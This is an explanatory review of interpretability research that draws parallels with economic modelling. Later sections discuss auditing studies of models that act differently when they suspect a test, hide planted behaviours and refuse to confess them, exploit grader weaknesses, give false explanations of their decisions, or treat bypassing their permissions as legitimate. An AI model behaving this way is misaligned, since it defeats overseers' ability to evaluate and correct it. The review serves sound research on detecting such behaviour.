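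The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to build up the advice during training, adding to it each time the weights change. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could, in a reasonable time, learn more from its code than its inputs and outputs reveal. If a network's weights could end up scrambled like this, the finished network would be practically impossible to analyse, but someone who had watched it form might still understand it. ARC conjectures that finding the advice need take no longer than the training, which would roughly double the computation needed to make a model. This wouldn't help a regulator who receives only the finished weights. The advice would also have to be taken on trust, since ARC doesn't require that anyone can check it.

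Work on trained networks has barely begun. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights after that layer. The advice here consists of tables that describe the network's output as a polynomial in its inputs. Calculating the average from these tables requires summing an infinite series, and ARC had found an efficient way to do this only when the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input. In a personal account of ARC's work, a researcher says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure "will be a huge red flag".

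Real inputs are another problem, because they don't follow a bell curve, and studying a model's weights won't show how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC would accept sampling to learn about the inputs, on the grounds that nobody has optimised the outside world to deceive us, whereas training might produce a model that does. It plans to learn a mathematical description of the inputs from examples and then calculate what the model does with them, but has spent little time on this so far.

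### Hard problems and long proofs

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies how much computation it takes to find a circuit in an MLP. It proves that many versions of this task are intractable, which means that unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are wrong, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Several versions remain intractable even if an approximate answer will do, but some less ambitious ones are feasible.

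These results concern the hardest possible networks, and the ones that training produces may be easier. ARC also wants to find a network's average output rather than a circuit, but finding the exact average is no easier in general. A ReLU network can represent any logical formula, so a method that could always tell whether a network's average output is exactly zero could also tell whether a given logical formula can be true, which is a famously hard problem. The matching sampling principle requires only an estimate about as accurate as sampling would give.

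In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a list, then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each one rather than only estimate its accuracy. Running a model on every possible list always provides such a proof, but the proof becomes impossibly long for larger models. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the model works. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding led to guaranteed minimums closer to the model's actual accuracy.

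The main obstacle was an accumulation of small errors with no apparent structure. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign. If a calculation contains 10,000 errors of 0.001 each, the worst possible total is 10, but if their signs are random and independent, the total is typically only about 0.1. ARC avoids very long proofs by assuming the errors are independent until it finds a reason not to, so it can get a useful estimate where a proof would give a useless bound. But the estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate for any particular network, and the errors may not cancel if a few are very large or if they have a common cause.

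David Matolcsi's series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) criticises the programme in separate essays on finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. An ARC researcher replies that the series appeared before most of the recent progress and leaves out much of what ARC now considers central. That reply is fair for random networks, but ARC has still not worked out how to find explanations for trained ones. Without those explanations, its method can't estimate how often a real model will misbehave.

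## Whether an explanation still holds when conditions change

The Alignment Research Center refuses to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Most explanations of economies and neural networks do assume this at some point, because researchers fit them to data from one period or one kind of input. Economists have spent decades checking whether such explanations still hold when policy changes. Two studies from 2025 do a similar check for neural networks, testing explanations on inputs unlike those the researchers used to develop them.

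### A representative fitted before the change

A representative agent can stop matching a population when policy changes, as the margin rule for share investors showed. The same can happen with the two households described earlier, which spend 90p and 40p of every extra pound. If they have always shared gains equally, a representative who spends 65p of every extra pound fits the past exactly. Suppose the government then sends £100 to the first household only. Neither household changes its habits, but total spending rises by £90, whereas the representative would spend only £65 more.

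Many policies deliberately treat people differently, so this problem is common. Kirman cites an example by Geweke in which an economist who relies on a representative agent miscalculates the effect of subsidies to production. Kirman also criticises the common shortcut of inventing a person who would choose the economy's current total purchases at current prices. An economist can always do this in the standard competitive model, but the invented person matches the economy only at that one point. If people buy 60 loaves at £1 each, two invented shoppers could both fit today's figures, yet at £1.10 one might buy 59 loaves and the other 30. The corrections that force an attribution graph to match a model's output on a single prompt have the same weakness.

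Failed predictions are also hard to interpret, because either the account of the components or the way of combining them could be wrong. Economists long puzzled over why American consumers adjust their spending so little when their income changes, since a single representative consumer who based spending on long-run income would react more strongly. Some concluded that people don't base their spending on long-run income. But Clarida built a model in which everyone does and people differ only in age, and total spending in the model was as smooth as in the data. The economists may therefore have rejected a correct theory of individuals because they had combined the individuals wrongly. An interpretability researcher whose circuit fails on new prompts faces the same ambiguity.

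### A representative who prefers what everyone rejects

Even a representative consumer whose purchases match the population's total at every price and income may prefer one situation when every person in the population prefers another. This can mislead economists, who often use the representative's preference between two policies as a sign of which is better for the population.

*Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) gives an extreme example with two people who have equal incomes and buy two goods. When the price of the first good doubles, each person needs 75% more income to be as well off as before, but the representative consumer needs only 12% more. So if that price doubles and both incomes rise by 40%, the representative consumer is better off even though both people are worse off.

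An economist calculates the representative's compensation in small steps, using total purchases. If the two people together buy ten units and the price rises by a penny, they need about 10p more. Jerison chose tastes for which this calculation is badly wrong. If either person's income is 3% below what would keep them as well off as at the start, they buy less than 1% as much of the first good as they would without the shortfall. At prices between the old and the new, the two people need different amounts of compensation, so an average amount is too little for one of them, who soon buys almost none of the good. Total purchases fall, which makes the next step of compensation smaller, and soon the other person stops buying too, so the economist concludes that further price rises hardly matter.

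Such tastes are unusual. The example involves a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises. In the first such example, which Jerison published in 1984, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have brought the representative into agreement with the population. Jerison also examined Lucas's calculation that a representative consumer would give up 42% of initial consumption to raise consumption growth from 3% to 6%. In models based on it, the compensation people needed differed from the representative's by less than 3.4%. Jerison's 2006 version of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* argues that the disagreement is likely to be small in most macroeconomic uses.

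The result is about misjudging wellbeing, which neurons don't have, so it doesn't apply directly to neural networks. But it is a clear case where a summary fully predicts a system's total behaviour and still leads to the wrong answer to a different question about the system's members.

### Testing whether fixed numbers stay fixed

Lucas thought economists could avoid unstable relationships by basing their models on people's preferences and on technology. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, point out that economists can test this claim. A model of people who plan ahead may still be wrong about what they want, what limits their choices or how they form expectations. If so, the numbers it treats as fixed may change when policy changes.

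They compared two types of small model of the American economy. The backward-looking type predicts inflation from its values in the past four quarters and from last quarter's output gap, which is the difference between actual output and an estimate of the economy's normal level. The forward-looking type starts from people and firms that plan ahead, and its equation for inflation is

inflation = *b*₀ + expected inflation next quarter + *b*₁ × output gap.

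By Lucas's argument, forward-looking models should be less affected by a change of policy. Estrella and Fuhrer tested this using the change at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in 1979, when Paul Volcker became chairman. They first checked that policy had changed. A rule describing how the bank set interest rates up to September 1979 had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points in those years and 1.85 afterwards.

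Next they fitted the models to data from 1966 to September 1979 and used them to predict each following quarter until the end of 1997. The backward-looking model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation and 0.94 with the actual output gap. The correlations were −0.90 and 0.18 for the simplest forward-looking model, and 0.64 and 0.11 for a version with longer-lasting shocks.

The forward-looking models had also fitted poorly before 1979, so these figures alone don't show that anything shifted. Estrella and Fuhrer tested whether the same parameter values could describe both periods. If the true values had stayed the same, differences as large as those they found for the backward-looking model would arise by chance about 35% of the time. The probability was 0.15% for the forward-looking model with longer-lasting shocks and practically zero for the simplest forward-looking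 model.

This is weaker evidence against the forward-looking models than it appears. In the simplest one, only the constants had shifted. Correcting for the small sample raised the 0.15% to 11%. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the change from the data, they found signs of a shift in the backward-looking model too, in 1983. The published version, *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 2003), concludes only that some forward-looking models "may be less stable" than backward-looking ones that fit better. That still counts against the assumption that a model built up from individuals must be the safer guide to a new policy.

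Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, tested a larger model of the type many central banks now use. They allowed its parameters to drift over time and let the people in the model know about the drift. The parameters for how slowly firms and workers adjust prices and wages moved with inflation, with adjustment happening more readily when inflation was high. This makes sense because a firm loses more by leaving its price alone when other prices are rising quickly. Many models treat the speed of adjustment as fixed, but it is the result of a decision, so Lucas's argument applies to it as much as to the old Phillips curve.

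Their estimates are imprecise because they had only 184 quarters of data. The model also assumed that the size of economic shocks stayed constant, so some of the changes in behaviour it estimated may actually have been larger shocks.

An estimate can also drift because the model uses a single person who represents the population badly. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez imagine an economy where people live for two periods, working in the first and living off their savings in the second. An economist models this economy as one person who lives forever, and estimates how patient that person is. The estimate depends partly on the mix of young and old, so it changes when the birth rate changes, even though everyone is as patient as before.

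### One set of brackets and two rules

A description of what a network's weights do can become wrong when the inputs change, even though the weights stay the same. Li and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer to classify strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like (()()), while every false string broke both rules. A model could therefore classify all of these strings correctly by counting brackets or by checking their nesting.

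The researchers then used new strings on which the two rules give different answers. The string `())(` has two opening and two closing brackets, but the third bracket has no opening bracket to match. A model that counts brackets will accept the string, while a model that checks nesting will reject it.

The researchers trained 270 models with one, two or three layers. The models differed in the number of attention heads, the order of the training examples, their starting weights and the strength of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. All of them classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On 1,000 new strings, 66 models accepted everything, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three rejected all of them. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples moved the share of rejected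 strings by more than 90 percentage points.

On new strings, twelve of the one-layer models followed a third rule that nobody had planned, accepting only strings that began with an opening bracket. On familiar data, this rule would have misclassified half of the false strings, so the models can't have relied on it there. Li and colleagues think the rule was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. In support of this, all twelve had trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded parts. Tests on familiar strings would not have revealed this behaviour.

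### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

To forecast which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. They started from a simple fact about nesting. Let

depth = opening brackets so far − closing brackets so far.

For `())(` the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. A string with equal numbers of both brackets is properly nested exactly when its depth never falls below zero.

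Some heads seemed to track depth. At the end of the string, they paid either more or less attention to every position with negative depth than to any other position. Li and colleagues counted a head as depth-tracking if it did this consistently in one direction on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They expected models with such heads to follow the nesting rule, and these models were more likely to do so on the new strings.

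A model's training settings also help to predict its rule. No one-layer model had a depth-tracking head, and none learned to check nesting, so the number of layers is enough to predict that they won't. But the heads also helped to predict the rule among models with the same number of layers and the same weight decay. In every such group whose members behaved differently from one another, at least three quarters of the models with a depth-tracking head rejected at least as many of the new strings as the median model without one.

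The researchers made this forecast by examining only how the models processed familiar strings. It indicates which rule a model probably follows, but doesn't predict how the model will classify a particular string. To measure how reliable the forecast was, the researchers also had to check how a large group of similar models behaved on new strings, and few developers can train 270 versions of a large language model.

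### Heads that changed role

Li and colleagues call most of the depth-tracking heads sign-matching heads. When a string ended at a negative depth, these heads attended mainly to positions with negative depth. Otherwise, they attended mainly to positions with zero or positive depth. All the new strings ended at depth zero, so the sign-matching heads should have attended mainly to the zero or positive positions, but a quarter of them switched to the negative ones. Among all depth-tracking heads, 23% no longer met the definition on the new strings.

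The weights of these heads had not changed. The label failed because it described how the heads behaved on one set of inputs. Someone who had studied only familiar strings might have described each head accurately and still mispredicted its activity on unfamiliar ones.

The researchers also tested whether the models relied on these patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average, but had large effects on new strings. After the change, models with heads that always picked out negative depths followed the nesting rule less closely, while models with sign-matching heads followed it more closely. Sign-matching heads were therefore a good predictor that a model would check nesting, even though they seemed to interfere with the checking.

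Flattening attention in all the heads at once doesn't isolate the effect of one type of head, since a model may contain several types. Flattening one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. More seriously, Li and colleagues had sorted the heads by what they did on the *new* strings. When they sorted them by what they did on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would know, flattening attention tended to make models with either type follow the nesting rule less closely. So the evidence that some predictive heads work against the rule depends on information available only after the conditions change.

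The effects of ablation on familiar and new strings correlated at only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that models may contain backups that make up for the lost attention patterns on familiar strings but are unreliable on new ones. If so, a component that looks unimportant when ablated on familiar inputs may matter a great deal in unusual cases, which are often the ones safety researchers care about.

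### Checking a known mechanism on each new input

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked with a much larger network, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 8 billion weights. They wanted to predict whether it would answer a question correctly when the wording or format changed. The five tasks were:

- completing a sentence with the name that appears only once;
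- judging whether a price lies between two others;
- naming the country a city is in;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions;
- following an instruction to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, begins with a small causal model of how the network solves the task. In the name task, this model has one key variable, which records whether the name that appears only once comes first or second. The method then has four steps:

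1. On familiar prompts that the network answers correctly, find where its activity stores the variable.
2. Run the network on a new prompt, such as one with the names of Chinese poets, and save the activity from that place. Suppose that the answer is the second name.
3. Copy the saved activity into a run on a familiar prompt in which "Anna" comes first, "Tom" comes second and the right answer is "Anna". If the activity really means "second", the network should now answer "Tom".
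4. Repeat this with many familiar prompts and count how often the result is as expected. A low share suggests that the network did not compute the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer is probably wrong.

A second method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a simple classifier to read the variable from the same place in the network. If the classifier's confidence in the value is low, the method predicts that the network's answer will be wrong.

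The researchers compared these methods with two that don't require knowing the mechanism. One uses the network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the words of its answer. The other trains a classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the network's activity at the last token of the prompt. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The confidence column shows the score for the best of several confidence measures.

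| Change to the prompts | Network's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

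Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes tested, and its average score was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was much less consistent on familiar prompts, where the probe did better on three of the five tasks. Value probing usually did worse than counterfactual simulation, and on some tasks it did worse than confidence.

The city task shows the difference most clearly. Each prompt gave two example cities with their country and asked about a third city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the network was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

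These tests are easier than many real changes in one respect, because Huang and colleagues altered only details that should not affect how to solve the task. The known mechanism was therefore still the right one to look for. They took each mechanism from earlier research, which limits the method to tasks somebody has already studied. For the exam questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra, they knew only how the network picks an option from a list, and counterfactual simulation did little better than confidence. They argue that even this partial knowledge helps.

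The method also requires running the network on the new prompt first, then many more times on familiar prompts with the copied activity. It can flag an answer as suspect before anyone relies on it, but developers can't use it to identify in advance which prompts will cause trouble. A high score also doesn't guarantee few false alarms. Huang and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but in practice most answers may be right. If a network errs 4% of the time and a method flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, nearly three-quarters of its warnings will be false.

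Evidence from other networks is limited. On the city task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 for a model with 13 billion weights, compared with 0.649 for confidence, but the researchers made this comparison only on familiar prompts. They didn't use the method on a model with 70 billion weights because it needed too much computation.

### Causal and correlational evidence

The two studies seem to disagree about what makes a good predictor. Huang and colleagues found that many patterns in the network's activity predicted correct answers on familiar prompts, but only the few that caused the answers still did so on new prompts. Li and colleagues found attention patterns that predicted behaviour on new strings even when the models did not depend on them.

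Results from different probe placements support Huang and colleagues. On prompts with Chinese names, the same kind of probe scored 0.607 at the last token and 0.806 where the network stored the key variable. But there were exceptions. When they reworded the name task, a probe on activity unrelated to the variable scored 0.749, higher than the 0.665 for a probe on the variable itself.

The studies' results may conflict because the researchers asked different questions. Li and colleagues compared many models and asked which rule each had learned. They could identify the rule from any lasting trace of it, even one that had no effect on the model's output. Huang and colleagues studied one network and asked whether its calculation had worked on a particular prompt. A pattern that plays no part in that calculation may look the same whether the calculation succeeds or fails.

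Knowing that a component affects a network's output isn't enough to predict that output either. Huang and colleagues found activity in early layers that strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it would be right. They think the network computes these early steps easily whether its final answer is right or wrong, so the errors arise later. A useful predictor has to vary with the outcome, and an experiment showing that a component is important doesn't establish that it does.

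Correlational evidence carries the same risk as a Phillips curve, because the correlation may depend on how the models learned. Li and colleagues' models all had the same basic design and learned from the same strings, so a depth-tracking head may not mean the same thing in a model with a different training history. Causal evidence also depends on the inputs used in the experiment, as the small effects of ablation on familiar strings showed. Li and colleagues therefore propose judging any explanation, causal or not, by whether it predicts behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it. Estrella and Fuhrer recommend much the same for economic models, but warn that passing such a test shows only that a model was stable across changes that have already occurred. Their warning also applies to explanations of neural networks.

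### Anticipation and further training

People may change their plans as soon as a government announces a tax, but a deployed network's weights stay the same whatever an experimenter intends. The network may respond to signs in a prompt that someone is testing it, but it does so through weights that the researcher can inspect. Researchers can also create new conditions whenever they like, whereas Estrella and Fuhrer had to rely on the few changes in monetary policy that had occurred.

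Further training changes a model's weights, and it can change how the model treats new inputs without visibly affecting how it treats familiar ones. Most of Li and colleagues' one-layer models appeared to judge new strings by their first bracket for part of training, and many later stopped. Models that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had reached 99% accuracy on familiar strings. A developer who worked out a model's rule when it reached 99% accuracy and then kept training it could have ended up with a model that followed a different rule but had the same test score.

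## Whether looking inside beats watching behaviour

Li and colleagues' bracket models had the same test scores but followed different rules, so a forecaster who looks inside a model could in principle beat one who only watches its behaviour. Researchers can test this directly by comparing the two kinds of forecast on the same behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, methods that look inside the model gave better forecasts, but on tasks whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out. In August 2026, researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme published a comparison on behaviour that nobody had explained in advance, and access to the model's activations made no difference to forecast accuracy.

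### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

One of their cases concerns Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights. A user asked it to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, it misstated the range in one of 30. With the names `upper` and `lower`, it still made the error 57% of the time.

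In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of such cases automatically. They ran each model on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and took 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and picked out unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time. It then ran about 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses every time. A separate model counted how often the behaviour still occurred.

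The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they discarded everything in between. This gap guards against sampling error. With 30 responses, the typical error is about 9 points for a rate near 50% and about 13 for the difference between two such rates. The false claims were hard to spot, because each concerned an edit the investigator had thought worth trying. After the researchers removed vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results they couldn't repeat, 1,294 claims remained for Gemma and 1,497 for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

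A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline it had nothing else to go on. In the other conditions it could also use one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. The predictor chose the passage and the question.
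- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in prose.
- A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features, with their labels, at each position the predictor asked about.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains how to train the second tool when nobody knows what an activation means. Another network has to rebuild the activation from the tool's description alone. Training reduces the average of |*h* − *h*′|², where *h* is the original activation and *h*′ is the rebuilt one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced autoencoders that recover 60% to 80% of the variation in activations this way.

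The table gives the results for Gemma with three predictors. Scores use the same scale as in the previous section, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

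No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them clearly lowered Gemini's score. Karvonen and colleagues looked for a setup in which the tools would help, but found none. They repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and on all 4,433 of Gemma's claims before filtering. They also varied the number of tool calls from two to ten and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64, which changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004 relative to the baseline. Another model, Claude Fable 5, adjusted the instructions and settings for each tool overnight, also without a gain.

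### Why the tools added nothing

The tools did affect the predictor's estimates, and sometimes improved them. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would stop recommending MiniLM if the user added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma had encoded MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

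In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming anyone, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default probably wouldn't matter. Without the descriptions, it had identified the default as the only place the name appeared.

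Overall, the natural-language autoencoder made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The descriptions almost never contained a cause. For 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 look for any statement that the edited part of the prompt produced the behaviour. It found such a statement for three claims (0.6%), and searching every position in the conversation raised this to only 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared more often, for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But nearly all of that information was already visible in the conversation, and adding it to the baseline forecast improved the score by just 0.001.

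Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions suggesting that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues gave older Claude models a plain description of this behaviour and three others from the same work, and asked for possible causes. For each behaviour, the cause that the tool had suggested was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. That weakens the defence, although someone must still work out which guess is right.

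### Behaviour that is hard to test from outside

*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the researchers' account of their work for other specialists, says the test favours behavioural methods. Every correct answer comes from editing a prompt, so every behaviour tested depends on something visible that a person can edit. In a comment below the account, one of the researchers called the test fair and the result a reason to think less of the tools for looking inside models, but said the test wasn't where they had expected those tools to be most useful.

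The author gave two harder cases. A model might refrain from seriously harming someone because it processes the situation as a possible test, without mentioning this in its output. Testers could check this by making the scenario more realistic, but a realistic scenario in which a model has the chance to kill someone is very hard to build. Or a model might give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice, while its activations show that it detected them.

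A hypothetical example shows how much the first case could matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves in conversations it classifies as tests, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. If it classifies 80% of tests and 10% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 1% of tests and 4.5% of real conversations. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct this underestimate. A tool that could pick out the fifth of tests that the model didn't classify as tests would let testers measure the 5% rate.

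Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that natural-language autoencoders can detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Nobody can observe what a model believes, so they changed things that ought to affect it. Making test prompts more realistic reduced the signs of suspicion or left them unchanged in all 11 tests they tried. The signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. They also appeared in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports rates of 26% for one set of programming tasks and under 1% for real conversations on Claude's website.

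These percentages can't be used directly in the calculation above. The researchers counted a transcript as showing suspicion if the tool found a sign of it at any of 50 randomly chosen positions, so checking more positions would raise the percentage. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the tool also found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. The measurements are more useful for comparing tests.

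The contest results also bear on how AI companies use these tools. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* cites a claim from a recent Anthropic safety report that a model had viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. The researchers consider such claims only suggestive when they rest on activations alone.

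### Finding behaviour that somebody planted

Interpretability tools look better in auditing games like the one Amodei cited, where three of four teams found a flaw that another team had planted in a model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human players with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The agent questioned a model at length, then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was right.

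Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of games. The best three tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. They gave the model many varied openings to continue, such as the first words of its own answer or a blank user message, and showed the agent the results. Tools that did use the internals helped with one group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points.

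A sparse autoencoder helped in some cases. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to a specific law, and the agent identified this in only one of 16 games. It succeeded in eight when given a list of active features, several of which concerned regulation, but in 15 when it had the model complete answers that another program had started.

A model that keeps a secret offers a simpler test. In the game from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a model gives hints about a word that it has learned never to say. The word can still be detectable in the model's internal activity. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports that when the secret word was "smile", its probability, calculated from the activity of intermediate layers, peaked around layers 30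 to 37.

The oracles in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. In a second game, where the model followed a hidden instruction, the oracles scored 59% and the best earlier internal method scored 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best external methods in two of three games. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) warns that such scores are hard to interpret, since an oracle might just reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that.

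Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a harder game with a model trained to exploit supposed weaknesses in the system that graded it. An agent had to discover that the model had learned about these weaknesses, not just notice odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. With a natural-language autoencoder, the agent could sometimes do this without seeing the training data. Dubach puts the success rate at 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the alternatives. Sparse autoencoders didn't help. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it did well with search alone, and adding the natural-language autoencoder didn't improve its results.

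The August 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues suggests why the tools do better in these games. Training a model to have one narrow behaviour leaves something unusual in its activations. An auditor can look for a concept that is active although nothing in the prompt mentions it, such as the secret word. When Gemma misreads `randomNum`, however, the cause is an ordinary feature of the prompt, and listing active concepts doesn't distinguish it from the rest of the prompt. A flaw that arises by accident in training might resemble either case.

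### Predicting a planted rule

Most auditing games test whether someone can identify a behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone could predict a model's individual decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small model to answer yes or no by following planted rules, which used between one and four of ten pieces of information. A model might say yes if logging is off and the risk score is above 70. A predictor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to forecast others.

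Some of the models had also learned to explain their real rule, some had learned to give a convincing false one, and some had no training in explaining themselves. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| What the predictor had besides ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
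| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model to explain its decisions worked best when it answered honestly. Otherwise, relevance patching, a refinement of the gradient estimates described earlier, worked best. It beat using the ten decisions alone by four or five points, and the advantage grew to about ten points when the predictor had seen only three decisions. Circuit tracing, the technique behind attribution graphs, made little difference.

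Zhong and colleagues think the successful methods measured how much each piece of information affected the decision, whereas the others mostly detected which pieces were present. That fits the descriptions of Gemma's activations, which included few causes. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradients, so gradients might have helped with natural behaviour too.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

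gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2),

where *I* is the information, in natural units, that the tool's output gives about the answer beyond what the predictor already has. If *I* is 0.02, the gain is at most ten percentage points. If the tool only repeats what is in the conversation, *I* is zero and so is the gain, however accurate its output may be.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already put sparse autoencoders through a practical contest in 2025. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds that were not in the training data. They compared classifiers that used the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, which calculates

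score = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *vₙhₙ* + *b*

directly from the activity *h*. Training chooses the *v*'s and *b* so that harmful requests score high. The probe did better, especially on unfamiliar requests. Autoencoders trained on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave up most of its basic research on the technique, though it kept autoencoders as one tool among others.

A linear probe also looks inside the network, so the result counts against one way of dividing activity into components but leaves open whether internal information is useful. But using a probe doesn't require understanding what any neuron or feature does, so probes give little support to the idea that understanding a network's parts helps predict its overall behaviour.

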